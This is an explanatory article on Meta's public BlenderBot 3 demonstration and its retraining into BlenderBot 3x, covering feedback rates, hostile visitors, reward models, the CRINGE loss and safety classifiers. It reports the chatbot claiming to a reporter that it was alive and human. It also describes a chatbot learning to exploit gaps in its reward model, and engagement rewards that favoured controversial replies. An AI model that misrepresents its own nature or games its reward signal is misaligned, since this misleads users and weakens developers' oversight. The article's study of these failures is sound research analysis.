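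It is also unclear what the 260,000 figure covers. Pineau described the rates as coming from "feedback provided by 25 percent of participants on 260K bot messages". Government Technology took this to mean 260,000 conversations, more than Meta had collected. If the figure covered every message the bot had sent, the 70,000 conversations would have averaged fewer than four bot messages each, but the average was about twelve in the data that Meta analysed later. The 260,000 may therefore be only the messages sent to people who gave feedback. The total number of inappropriate replies would then have been higher, and flags undercount bad replies in any case.

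The 0.11% is also the wrong figure for much of what made the news. A visitor flagging a reply that said Trump was president would most naturally have chosen "Nonsensical / Incorrect", a category with twelve times as many flags. The rate also doesn't measure how serious the worst replies were, because a mildly rude reply and an antisemitic conspiracy theory each counted as one message.

Ghermezian (2022) reported the chatbot's antisemitic replies in The Algemeiner, a Jewish newspaper, under the headline *Meta’s Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Spews ‘Unacceptable’ Antisemitic Conspiracy Theory*. Futurism thought it fitting that a company with Facebook's record on misinformation should have a chatbot that spread it. Marcus told Thorbecke that such systems "just don't understand the world that they're talking about". He thought that their fluent language came from the vast amount of human writing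 they were trained on, and that people could not rely on what they said. TechYes made a related point about the Zuckerberg replies, taking them as a sign that most chatbots have no coherent opinions. Fortune (2022) was more sympathetic in an article of 9 August. It found Pineau's argument fair, since hardly anyone would want a company to release a dangerous chatbot as a finished product, and thought Meta was trying hard to make this one safer.

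Marcus and Pineau disagreed less than the coverage suggested. Both presented the bot as unfit to be a product, but they differed over whether the public should use it in that state. The trial gives Pineau some support, because its 15 flagged messages had not prepared anyone for the first weekend. But the most embarrassing subjects were easy to predict. A few paid testers told to ask about the last election, Jewish people and Meta's chief executive would probably have found replies like these before launch, and Meta's researchers had run similar exercises with crowdworkers in 2020.

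### What publicity did to the conversations

Xu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that many conversations after the launch centred on divisive political issues or on Facebook, Meta and its chief executive. People in the trial, which took place before any news articles or social media posts about the chatbot, had talked much less about these subjects. They had also held far fewer adversarial conversations and triggered the safety classifier less often.

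The researchers saw publicity as an important influence. They published no figures for the comparison, so the size of the change is unknown. The two groups also differed in more than what they had read, since visitors in the trial had responded to an advertisement, while many later ones were curious about a Meta product. Woolf asked about Zuckerberg before there was any scandal to read about, so some of this interest came from Meta's name rather than the coverage. Still, the early coverage gave readers the idea of provoking bad replies. Each new screenshot could attract more people who wanted one of their own, which would increase the hostile share of the data Meta hoped to train on.

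Much of the traffic seems to have come at launch. The 70,000 conversations that Pineau reported for the first four days equal about 30% of the 227,637 that visitors had agreed to share by 17 November. This percentage is approximate because her total may include conversations that people chose not to share.

Xu and colleagues thought that the website's design also affected how visitors behaved. They contrasted it with LIGHT, where players had a character and a score, and most behaved well. BlenderBot 3 was supposed to play a human character too, but they suspected that the site did not make this clear enough. With nothing else to do on the page, many visitors tested the bot or talked to it about being a bot. In a separate study of the interface, the researchers found that giving the bot a friendly cartoon face could encourage friendlier conversations.

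Meta kept the bot online, whereas Microsoft had withdrawn Tay. A banner stayed on the screen, warning visitors that the model had problems and telling them that their feedback could help improve it. Xu and colleagues used conversations up to 17 November 2022 in their experiments, but the dataset they released also includes later ones. The site was still running when they put the retrained BlenderBot 3x on it and collected ratings from the public in 957 conversations. The demonstration therefore lasted well beyond the August controversy, but exactly when it ended is unclear because their June 2023 paper gives no closing date.

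## What the recorded conversations showed, August to November 2022

Between the launch on 5 August and 17 November 2022, visitors to the BlenderBot 3 website shared 227,637 conversations with Meta, containing about 5.2 million messages. Xu and colleagues analysed them before training the next version. Conversations averaged 23 messages, and visitors' messages averaged about ten words. About 31% of visitors rated at least one of the bot's messages, but 81% of conversations contained no ratings.

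### Standard and adversarial conversations

To separate ordinary visitors from hostile ones, Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the website's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. By this measure, 60,128 conversations, or 26%, were adversarial. They write in their summary that 30% of "conversationalists" were adversarial, but they counted conversations, and one person could hold several. The 30% figure is closer to the adversarial share of messages, which was 29%.

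The rule is crude for individual conversations, because a single flag is enough to make one with fewer than 20 messages adversarial. A visitor who asked one clumsy question about a massacre could be grouped with someone who typed slurs for an hour. Xu and colleagues called the split "relatively arbitrary" and tried two others. They found that 42% of conversations were adversarial with a limit of 2%, and 47% with a limit of 1%. At 1%, a single flag is enough in any conversation shorter than 100 messages, so the classifier probably flagged something in about half of all conversations.

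A bigger weakness is that the split depends on the deployed filter, which had an F1 score of only 51 out of 100 on these same conversations. A visitor who asked polite, leading questions about Jewish people and money could have stayed under any of the limits. Crowdworkers who later judged a sample of the messages found 23.0% of visitors' messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 4.8% in standard ones. Standard conversations contain far more messages, so if these rates hold for the whole dataset, about a third of visitors' inappropriate messages are in conversations labelled standard.

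### The quality of the messages

Three crowdworkers rated each of about 13,000 messages as good or bad, giving a reason for each bad rating, and the majority decided the label. These labels later became training data. The table shows the results with the 5% limit.

| | Visitors, standard | Visitors, adversarial | Bot, standard | Bot, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 75.4% | 45.5% | 85.5% | 77.2% |
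| Inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Ignoring the last message | 9.1% | 14.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| Nonsensical | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Off topic | 4.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Repeating | 1.8% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

The bot scored better than its visitors in both groups, but the comparison favors the bot. The filter had already replaced the worst of its drafts with a change of subject, while nothing screened what visitors typed. Visitors also had no obligation to be good conversation partners. Someone who ignored the bot's question about hobbies and asked about Mark Zuckerberg was testing a research chatbot, which was the website's purpose.

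Even in adversarial conversations, most of the visitors' bad messages were not rude. Crowdworkers rated 54.5% of the messages bad. Inappropriate messages accounted for 23 percentage points of that, and the rest ignored the bot, made no sense, went off topic or were repetitive. Ju and colleagues had found much the same in their early sample of 527 utterances. Removing only the abuse would still leave many messages that a chatbot shouldn't imitate.

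The bot was about four times as likely to write something inappropriate in an adversarial conversation as in a standard one. (One passage of the paper gives the adversarial rate as 2.2% instead of 2.4%.) Xu and colleagues attribute this to visitors who goaded the bot or were abusive themselves. The bot may also have provoked some of the abuse, since a visitor who gets three nonsensical answers in a row may start swearing. Provocation accounts for only part of the problem. The crowdworkers' rates, applied to all 2.76 million bot messages, imply about 31,000 inappropriate ones, nearly 12,000 of them in standard conversations.

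The pattern also holds with a limit of 1% instead of 5%. Crowdworkers approved of 80.7% of visitors' messages in standard conversations and 55.2% in adversarial ones, and found 0.3% and 1.8% of the bot's messages inappropriate, respectively.

### How much the flags missed

Visitors flagged 0.10% of the bot's messages as inappropriate over these three and a half months, almost the same rate as Joelle Pineau had reported in the first days. Crowdworkers rated about 6,000 of the bot's messages for this comparison and judged 1.1% inappropriate, about eleven times the visitors' rate. Because that figure is based on only about 70 inappropriate messages, the true rate could be between about 0.8% and 1.4%. Even 0.8% is eight times the rate visitors reported.

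Visitors also underreported other faults. Crowdworkers judged that 8.5% of the bot's messages were off topic or ignored the visitor, while visitors marked 0.85% that way. Crowdworkers rated 6.0% of messages as nonsense, compared with 1.0% for visitors. Counting every kind of fault, crowdworkers rated 16.9% of messages bad, and visitors gave a thumbs-down to 2.2%.

Visitors flagged 0.099% of the bot's messages as inappropriate in standard conversations and 0.104% in adversarial ones, although crowdworkers found that inappropriate messages were four times as common in the adversarial group. There was roughly one flag for every six inappropriate messages in standard conversations and one for every 23 in adversarial ones, so Meta could not correct for the missed messages by multiplying the flags by a single constant. The most likely reason for the difference is that people trying to get a slur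 out of a chatbot are pleased when it appears and don't want to report it. A low flag rate is therefore poor evidence that a bot is safe, especially when many of its visitors are hostile.

### Whether the flags were right

Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate messages that visitors had already marked. The workers judged each message for themselves, and the table shows how often they called it good.

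| Visitor's feedback | Share of bot messages | Rated good, all | Rated good, standard | Rated good, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 95% | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 2.26% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Inappropriate | 0.10% | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Off topic | 0.85% | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Nonsensical | 1.04% | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Other | 0.21% | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |

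Across all reasons, crowdworkers approved of about half the messages that visitors had disliked. A thumbs-down was still informative, because a disliked message was about three times as likely to be bad as one without feedback. A thumbs-up was much less informative, since unrated messages were mostly good anyway.

Mistaken flags make the undercount worse. Crowdworkers rated 2,272 messages that visitors had flagged as inappropriate and found about 1,230 of them (54.2%) bad for any reason. An estimated 31,000 messages were inappropriate, so visitors correctly flagged at most about 4% of them as inappropriate.

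Visitors may have been right in some of their disagreements with the crowdworkers, though. The website's menu had one entry for both nonsensical and incorrect replies. A visitor from Coney Island would know that the Thunderbolt was gone, while a crowdworker might see nothing wrong with a fluent sentence about it. Majority voting can also overrule the one worker who notices an insult.

Later work with language models gives some support to the visitors. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and had models revise them, with or without a simulated user's complaint. A large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it, and a small one fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. Where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the error, they asked another model to pick the better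 of the two revisions. For the large model's revisions, the judge chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time, close to chance. The judges were language models, so the result only suggests that human raters may also miss such errors.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports less encouraging results. It found that most negative feedback followed an unsatisfying answer, but training on that feedback improved a model on one benchmark and not on a harder one.

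### Honest feedback in hostile conversations

Visitors in adversarial conversations wrote far worse messages than other visitors, but their dislikes were about as accurate (last two columns of the table). Crowdworkers rated 35.6% of the messages these visitors had marked off topic as good, compared with 38.8% in standard conversations, a difference small enough to be chance. The adversarial group agreed with the crowdworkers slightly more often than the standard group did on "nonsensical", but less often on thumbs-up and on "inappropriate", where crowdworkers rated 50.0% of the messages it had marked as good, against 44.0% for the standard group.

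Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the feedback in these conversations was genuine. One reason may be that many people in the group weren't trolls and had only set off the filter. Trolls could also screenshot the replies to provocative questions, but they had little to gain from false ratings, which had no visible effect because any retraining was months away.

User-based filtering will discard many accurate dislikes if developers treat rude messages as evidence that a person's ratings are false. Likes warrant more suspicion, because crowdworkers rated 19.1% of the liked messages in adversarial conversations bad, compared with 8.3% in standard ones. Developers would not want a chatbot to copy an insult because a user liked it. However, these figures are averages over thousands of people and could mask a small group who deliberately give false ratings.

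### The interface study

Some of the missing feedback was due to the website itself. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, a study of human-computer interaction (HCI) on the site, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) argued that people normally know whom they are talking to and why, whereas visitors to a research chatbot arrive with no purpose and no idea of what the chatbot is or what it can do. They have to work out what sort of conversation is possible while they are having it.

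The researchers paid 40 people in the United States $100 each for a 90-minute remote session. Participants chatted with the bot for 10 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud, answered 14 questions on a five-point scale, and then gave a long interview. Only half of them saw a simple, abstract face beside the conversation. The researchers compared the two groups, as well as asking about the face, because they suspected that people might not notice its effect on them.

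They were right about that, since most participants said the face had made no difference. But those who saw it rated the bot's emotional awareness 3.5 on average, against 2.5 without the face, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. They also rated it higher for engagingness (3.8 against 3.2) and coherence (3.6 against 3.0), but the evidence for those differences is weaker. The researchers compared 13 ratings, so one could easily reach the usual threshold of significance by luck, and only the difference in emotional awareness looks reliable.

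Xu and colleagues later cited the study as evidence that a friendly face can help engage visitors in friendly conversations, but the experiment measured what people thought of the bot, not how they treated it. Participants rated its friendliness almost the same with the face (4.2) as without it (4.1). They were also paid volunteers with a researcher listening, so they were unlikely to provoke the bot.

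In interviews, participants said they wanted an explanation mostly when a reply was wrong or made no sense, but they had to interrupt the conversation to open the "Why This Message" window or click a thumb. One said they would not evaluate a chat until it was over. So the more absorbing the bot was, the less people wanted to stop and rate it. On the questionnaire, participants put their willingness to give feedback at around 4 out of 5, but visitors to the public website rated fewer than one message in twenty.

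Behrooz and colleagues suggested asking for feedback between topics or when the person seems to be losing interest, and explaining the model's failures without being asked. They also recommended adding a second voice to the page, separate from the chatbot's, to explain the system's behavior, for example when the safety classifier has stopped a topic. Participants liked this voice, and one compared it to the hints a games console gives a new player. They also liked a button for changing the subject.

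The researchers' advice to avoid the word "bot" is harder to accept. Participants associated it with customer service, and one proposed a name such as "Buddy" or "Friend". But BlenderBot 3 had already told a reporter that it was alive and human, so the word "bot" is a useful correction, even if a friendlier name might make for better small talk. The researchers acknowledged that many of their results were not statistically significant and that people's views might change with longer use.

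### The public dataset

In June 2023, Meta published the conversations, as Shuster and colleagues had promised at launch. Xu and colleagues said the release was the first of its kind that they knew of and about ten times larger than earlier releases.

The exact size of the release is uncertain. The project's website and the paper's introduction give over 353,000 conversations, 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback, while a later section of the paper gives 5.9 million messages and 154,000 pieces of feedback. Both totals exceed those of the set analysed above because the release includes conversations held after 17 November. By the larger count, the additional 125,000 or so conversations average about eight messages each, a third of the earlier average. Visitors may have become less patient by then, or the release may count short exchanges that the analysis left out.

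The dataset includes visitors' ratings and typed comments, along with crowdworkers' judgments of about 23,000 messages. Most of the conversations are with the released BlenderBot 3, but some are with other variants, so differences between conversations may come from the model as well as the visitor. Xu and colleagues also supplied a version without hostile visitors. It keeps only conversations in which the person never set off a safety classifier, which is stricter than the paper's 5% rule, and the classifier is different from the one on the website. Results on this version and on the paper's "standard" group therefore come from different sets of people.

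On the project's website, Xu and colleagues wrote that the data came from "the people who chose to share", meaning visitors who left a pre-ticked sharing box ticked. Visitors promised to leave out personal information, and Meta also ran software to remove identifying details before crowdworkers read the messages and before any training or release. The paper gives no error rate for this step. If the software missed a personal detail in one of every 10,000 messages, about 300 of the roughly three million visitor messages would be released with one. Removing names also does not disguise a person who has described an unusual job and a small town.

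### Learning from whether people kept talking

The dataset contained few ratings but many replies. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used the visitor's next message in place of an explicit rating. They tried several signals, including whether the visitor replied at all, whether the reply had at least 20 words, and whether it was joyful. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation so far whether a bot message would get that kind of reply. An earlier BlenderBot model with about 3 billion parameters, which Meta had released with its SeeKeR work, then drafted 20 possible messages, and the system sent the one with the highest score.

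Crowdworkers compared these replies with those of the ordinary model. The second column of the table is the share of comparisons the new reply won minus the share it lost. A language model labelled which replies were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| Signal | Lead over ordinary model | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
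| Visitor replied | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that kept people talking raised the share of controversial replies without improving quality. Pang and colleagues suggested that controversial replies may provoke visitors into answering once more. They concluded that signals based on length make a bot more controversial and unfriendly, but the evidence is mixed, because the 20-word signal did not raise the share of controversial replies and won more comparisons than any other. The joy signal gave a clearer result, halving controversial replies.

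The classifier may have learned some of this from the conversations. With the limit at 1%, adversarial conversations averaged 31 messages and standard ones 16. Longer conversations have more chances to set off the filter, which explains some of the gap, but people who came to fight with the bot also had a reason to keep talking. A system that rewards every reply treats their persistence as approval. Rewarding joy also has a drawback, as Pang and colleagues pointed out, because a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid talking about an injustice or a bad day.

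## Retraining on the conversations: BlenderBot 3x, June 2023

In June 2023, Xu and colleagues published BlenderBot 3x, the version of the chatbot that Meta had trained on the public's conversations. Those conversations had not changed BlenderBot 3's weights, so visitors' messages and ratings could affect the model only once Meta retrained it.

Visitors had rated only about one in twenty of the bot's 2.76 million messages, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict a rating for every message. They used the predicted ratings to train the chatbot to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. The retrained chatbot then wrote new replies, the reward model rated those too, and the researchers trained the chatbot again with the extra examples.

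### The reward model

Xu and colleagues trained several versions of the reward model on different data and tested them on messages where three crowdworkers all agreed. They also tested whether each version could tell safe messages from unsafe ones.

| Training data | Accuracy, good or bad | Accuracy, safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors' ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Visitors' ratings after user-based filtering | 82.0% | 79.7% |
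| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworkers' labels, ratings and safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Visitors gave 94,428 ratings. The researchers filtered these with cross-validation, dropping a visitor's ratings if too many of them disagreed with the model's predictions. This is close to per-user removal, which had done worse in the SafetyMix tests than methods that also scored each message. Here the filter added 1.3 points. It had few ratings by which to judge each visitor, because a conversation with any ratings contained only two or three on average. There may also have been few bad ratings to remove, since dislikes from hostile conversations had turned out to be about as accurate as other dislikes.

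The crowdworkers had labelled 22,928 messages, about a quarter as many, and their labels were far more useful. But the test favours those labels because it measures agreement with crowdworkers. A visitor who correctly marked a reply as false would be scored as wrong if three crowdworkers thought the reply was fine.

Xu and colleagues also varied the number of crowdworkers' labels. With only 1,931 labels and no public ratings, the reward model reached 82.5% accuracy, more than it had reached with all the unfiltered ratings. Adding the ratings to a small set of labels helped slightly, raising accuracy from 84.3% to 85.8% with 3,862 labels, for example. With 7,724 labels or more, the ratings never changed accuracy by more than half a point in either direction, although Xu and colleagues describe the training signal on the project's website as visitors' feedback combined with crowdworkers' annotations.

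The last row of the table is the version the researchers used for most of their experiments. Only about 1% of the bot's messages were inappropriate, so the researchers added older safety datasets. The safety score rose to 98.2% partly because the test messages came from Build-It Break-It Fix-It, one of the datasets they had added. A model with 3 billion parameters did slightly better (87.8% and 98.9%), but the researchers kept the 400-million-parameter one because it was faster and they had millions of messages to label. Its score of 87.5% means that it mislabeled about one in eight messages, even though the test used messages on which three people had agreed.

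### How the CRINGE loss works

Ordinary training can use only the replies labelled good. To learn from the bad ones, Meta had earlier tried DIRECTOR, but for BlenderBot 3x it chose the CRINGE loss. This changes only the training objective, so the finished chatbot has the same structure and speed as before.

The name stands for "contrastive iterative negative generation". When a language model chooses its next token, it first gives every candidate a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities. For each token of a bad reply, the CRINGE loss compares the score of that token with the score of an alternative that the model itself considers likely. The training program draws the alternative at random from the highest-scoring other tokens, favouring those with higher scores. *The CRINGE Loss* used the top five. The loss for one token is

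L_CR = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻)) ] = log [ 1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺) ]

where s⁻ is the score of the token in the bad reply, s⁺ is the score of the alternative, and the logarithm is the natural one. The total loss is

L = L_CE + α × L_CR

where L_CE is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the good replies and α sets how much the bad ones count.

Take the bot that answered a question about Formula 1 by writing "F1 is a metric". With invented numbers, suppose that after "F1 is a" the model gives "metric" a score of 3, "racing" a score of 2 and "key" a score of 1. "Metric" is the token to discourage, so the program draws an alternative from the other two. It picks "racing" 73% of the time and "key" 27% of the time. If it picks "racing", the calculation before and after some training looks like this:

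| | Score of "metric" | Score of "racing" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 2 | log(1 + e¹) = 1.31 |
| After | 1 | 3 | log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.13 |

Training lowers the score of "metric" and raises the score of "racing" to reduce the loss. The gradients for the two scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, and they shrink as the score of "racing" rises relative to that of "metric". In this example, their size falls from 0.73 to 0.12, so training changes the scores much less once the model clearly prefers the alternative.

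An older method, unlikelihood training, only lowers the probability of the unwanted token, and some of that probability may go to rare or nonsensical words. The CRINGE loss shifts it to a word the model already rated as plausible, which may still be wrong. In the example above, it would promote "key" more than a quarter of the time, and the method gives the model no information about what F1 means. *The CRINGE Loss* acknowledges that the model has to be fairly good already for its own alternatives to be useful.

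Like DIRECTOR, the method also penalizes harmless tokens in a bad reply. If the model gave "is" a score of 6 and the alternative a score of 2, the loss on "is" would be 4.02, three times the loss on "metric". Good replies that contain "is" counteract this penalty, which is one reason the weight α matters and the method needs plenty of good examples.

After training on the labelled replies, the researchers have the retrained model answer the original conversations. A classifier labels these answers, and the researchers train on the old and new examples together. The extra round helps because the retrained model makes different mistakes, which the first set of labels doesn't include.

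Earlier tests of the method mostly support repeating the process. When a 400-million-parameter chatbot replied to abusive Wikipedia comments, its share of safe replies rose from 59.4% to 94.5% after one round and 99.9% after a second. The classifier that measured this had also labelled the new training examples, but Perspective API, which was not used in the training, showed a similar rise, from 77.2% to 97.5% and then 99.9%. On the FITS conversations, the extra round raised the score on familiar topics from 17.5 to 18.0 but lowered it on new topics from 18.4 to 17.8, possibly because the model had begun to fit the familiar ones too closely. These experiments also assumed honest labels, and *The CRINGE Loss* names trolls as a reason to clean the data first.

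Meta's researchers later got better results from CRINGE by comparing pairs of answers than by labeling each answer simply good or bad. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. When they treated the better answer as good and the other as bad, the model won 47.7% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, as judged by a language model. They then changed the loss so that it weakened once the model clearly preferred the better answer, and the win rate rose to 54.7%. Two common methods for learning from pairs, PPO and DPO, reached 48.5% and 50.2%. DPO reached 53.6% with an extra round of training like the one CRINGE had received, so most of its disadvantage came from the missing round. A website that asks users to give a single reply a thumbs up or thumbs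 down collects only good or bad labels, not comparisons between answers.

### Comparisons on the 3-billion-parameter model

Xu and colleagues first used the smallest BlenderBot 3 to compare ways of retraining on the conversations, because repeating every experiment at 175 billion parameters would have taken too much computing power. They scored the chatbot's replies with the reward model and by their word overlap with replies that members of the laboratory had written or approved.

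| Added to the original training | Reward model's score | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Other public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| All visitors' messages | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All bot messages | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Bot messages that visitors rated | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| All bot messages, labelled by a reward model trained only on visitors' ratings | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Only the bot messages that the main reward model labelled good | 90.3% | 16.64 |
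| Good and bad bot messages, labelled by the main reward model | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, two rounds | 94.5% | 17.76 |

Training the chatbot to imitate its visitors made it worse, unlike imitating players in the LIGHT game, where both sides played characters. A third of the visitors' messages were poor, and many of the others were questions or requests. The researchers tested only bot messages, which they say might also explain some of the drop.

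Training directly on the rated messages raised the reward model's score by less than two points and gave the lowest word overlap in the table. When the researchers instead used the ratings to train a reward model that labeled all the bot's messages, the score rose to 89.5%. Coverage explains most of the difference, since the ratings apply to fewer than 5% of the messages. The reward model may also correct for some mistaken clicks.

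This row is the experiment's best evidence that public feedback is valuable, because its training labels involved no crowdworkers and it scored within a point of the main reward model. The gap in word overlap was larger (16.78 against 17.48), so the crowdworkers' labels still seem to have helped.

Other public datasets, including examples of good and bad replies, did not help. The researchers suspected that these conversations were too different from those on the website. The public may therefore have contributed more by supplying conversations, which showed what people said to such a bot and how it failed, than by judging its replies.

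Adding the bad replies to the good ones in training changed the reward model's score by a tenth of a point but raised word overlap from 16.64 to 17.48. The reward model's score has an obvious weakness, because the same model labelled the training examples and then scored the chatbot that learned from them. If it wrongly gives high scores to a certain kind of reply, training produces more of those replies and the score goes up. A second round lets the chatbot adapt further to such mistakes.

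The 94.5% therefore does not mean that 94.5% of the replies were good. (The researchers' commentary gives 90.4% for two rounds, but that is the table's figure for one round.) Word overlap, a more independent check, rose by 1.24 points, or about 8%. This suggests a real but modest improvement, though a good reply scores lower on this measure if it uses different words.

### The 175-billion-parameter model

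For the full-size version, Xu and colleagues started again from OPT-175B. They trained it on BlenderBot 3's original datasets and the website's conversations, using the CRINGE loss for three rounds. They labelled the bot's messages with the reward model and a new safety classifier. If a visitor had written anything unsafe, the researchers discarded the replies to that person that were labelled good and kept those labelled bad. The bad replies were still useful as examples of what to avoid, but training the chatbot to copy replies labelled good risked teaching it to go along with abuse.

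Before the second round, Meta's researchers examined the errors and found faults that the reward model had missed, such as repeated phrases and missing punctuation. They added simple rules to catch these and began using only labels in which the reward model was more than 80% confident. The missed faults confirm that a chatbot could learn to exploit gaps in the reward model, and they show that it helps to have people read the output between rounds.

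Crowdworkers then judged replies to 213 of the website's conversations. The researchers had kept these conversations out of the reward model's training and chosen only ones that were safe up to the point of the reply.

| Model | Good | Inappropriate | Off topic | Nonsensical | Ignoring the last message | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
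| After one round | 88.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 6.0% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| After two rounds | 90.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 5.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| After three rounds (BlenderBot 3x) | 94.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The share of bad replies fell from 14.7% to 5.6%. Chance would very rarely produce so large a drop in a sample this small, but it could explain some of the changes between rounds. The first round of retraining made the bot's replies more relevant but no more sensible, and nonsensical replies fell below their original level only in the third round.

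The sample is less useful as evidence about safety. The difference between 1.3% and 0.4% inappropriate is only a few replies, and none of these conversations had turned hostile. The reward model had learned to predict crowdworkers' judgements, so crowdworkers were the group most likely to approve of the result. They also judged single replies in conversations that visitors had held with the old bot, so the comparison didn't show how the new bot's mistakes would affect the rest of a conversation.

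The public's ratings avoid these problems. Meta put BlenderBot 3x on the website and compared it with BlenderBot 3 over a total of 957 conversations. Visitors gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's messages and 2.12% of BlenderBot 3's, and a thumbs-down to 1.40% and 1.63% respectively.

| Visitors' feedback | BlenderBot 3 | BlenderBot 3x |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 2.12% | 3.47% |
| Thumbs-down | 1.63% | 1.40% |
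| Inappropriate | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| Off topic | 0.67% | 0.30% |
| Nonsensical | 0.38% | 0.52% |
| Repeating | 0.15% | 0.26% |
| Other | 0.29% | 0.26% |

Likes rose by more than half, which is unlikely to be chance unless a few users liked everything. The fall in dislikes is too small to mean much. If visitors split evenly between the two models and each conversation contained four to twelve bot messages, each model sent roughly 2,000 to 6,000 messages. The rates of inappropriate replies would then be based on fewer than ten flags for the old model and fewer than five for the new one.

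Visitors and crowdworkers agreed that BlenderBot 3x stayed on topic better. Nonsense and repetition became rarer in the crowdworkers' test but slightly more common in the visitors' ratings. Xu and colleagues give little weight to these differences because the numbers are so small. Visitors did see whole conversations, though, and a model can repeat itself over ten replies without any single reply looking repetitive.

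Both models on the website used the new safety classifier, so the comparison isolates the effect of retraining the chatbot. Xu and colleagues note that the difference in inappropriate replies would probably have been larger against the original BlenderBot 3 with its original filter.

The researchers also tested whether a newer base model would have done as well without the conversations. They chose Llama, which Meta had released after BlenderBot 3 and which performed strongly on general benchmarks, and trained its 30-billion- and 65-billion-parameter versions on BlenderBot 3's original datasets. Crowdworkers rated 72.3% and 75.8% of their replies good, compared with 85.3% for the older model. The researchers suggest that, besides being smaller, Llama was at a disadvantage because its training text had not focused on dialogue, while OPT's had included Reddit discussions. They did not retrain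 Llama on the website's conversations, so the experiment does not show whether the nine-point gain depends on starting from a model that already chats well.

### The new safety classifier

Xu and colleagues also retrained the filter, adding crowdworkers' labels of messages from the website to the old filter's training data. The table gives each classifier's F1 score, out of 100, for finding unsafe messages.

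| Test messages | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 website | 51.4 | 98.4 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Wikipedia Toxic Comments | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| Build-It Break-It Fix-It, standard | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Build-It Break-It Fix-It, adversarial | 86.2 | 78.7 |

The researchers explain the old classifier's failure by its training data, which came from crowdworkers and Wikipedia comments rather than from a public chatbot.

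Part of the gap, however, arises because the website's records include only the unsafe replies that the old filter missed. If a chatbot drafts 1,000 unsafe replies and the filter blocks 900, it will catch none of the remaining 100 when tested on them later, although it caught 90% of the original drafts. The old classifier's score was well above zero, presumably because the test also included visitors' messages, which the filter had flagged but not removed from the record.

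The new classifier had not filtered any of the test messages, so it did not face this handicap. It had also learned from similar messages. Once Meta put it on the website, any unsafe reply that appeared there would be one it had missed, so a later test on those replies would understate its accuracy too. A fair comparison would need a sample of the chatbot's unfiltered drafts, labelled by people.

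Judging by the older test sets, the improvement does not carry over far. The score did not change on the conversations in which crowdworkers had goaded bots, and it fell 7.5 points on the adversarial Build-It messages, which workers had written to slip past a classifier. Xu and colleagues describe performance on the other tasks as similar, which is true of three of the four. The drop on the Build-It messages matters because a hostile user would turn to polite or figurative insults like these once the obvious ones stopped working.

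### Teaching the chatbot to refuse

A filter leaves the chatbot itself unchanged, so Xu and colleagues also looked for a way to make the 3-billion-parameter model safe without one. They drew test conversations from the website at four levels of hostility, from none of the messages flagged to at least 5% of them, and used the new safety classifier to rate the model's replies. The first three columns show the model's general conversational quality and its safety in harmless conversations, and the last shows its safety in the most hostile ones.

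| Training | Reward model's score | Word overlap | Safe replies, harmless | Safe replies, most hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 83.3% | 16.52 | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Good and bad replies, as above | 90.4% | 17.48 | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| + unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3% | 12.27 | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| + one fixed refusal | 39.7% | 13.82 | 100% | 99.4% |
| + varied refusals | 87.7% | 15.59 | 100% | 99.4% |
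| + varied refusals, and penalties for misplaced ones | 90.4% | 17.18 | 100% | 99.6% |
| + all of these except the fixed refusal | 88.8% | 17.35 | 100% | 99.8% |

After training on good and bad replies, the model was better at conversation but no safer. It gave slightly fewer safe answers to the most hostile visitors, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the reward model weighs many things besides safety, and that some of the replies it labelled good were unsafe.

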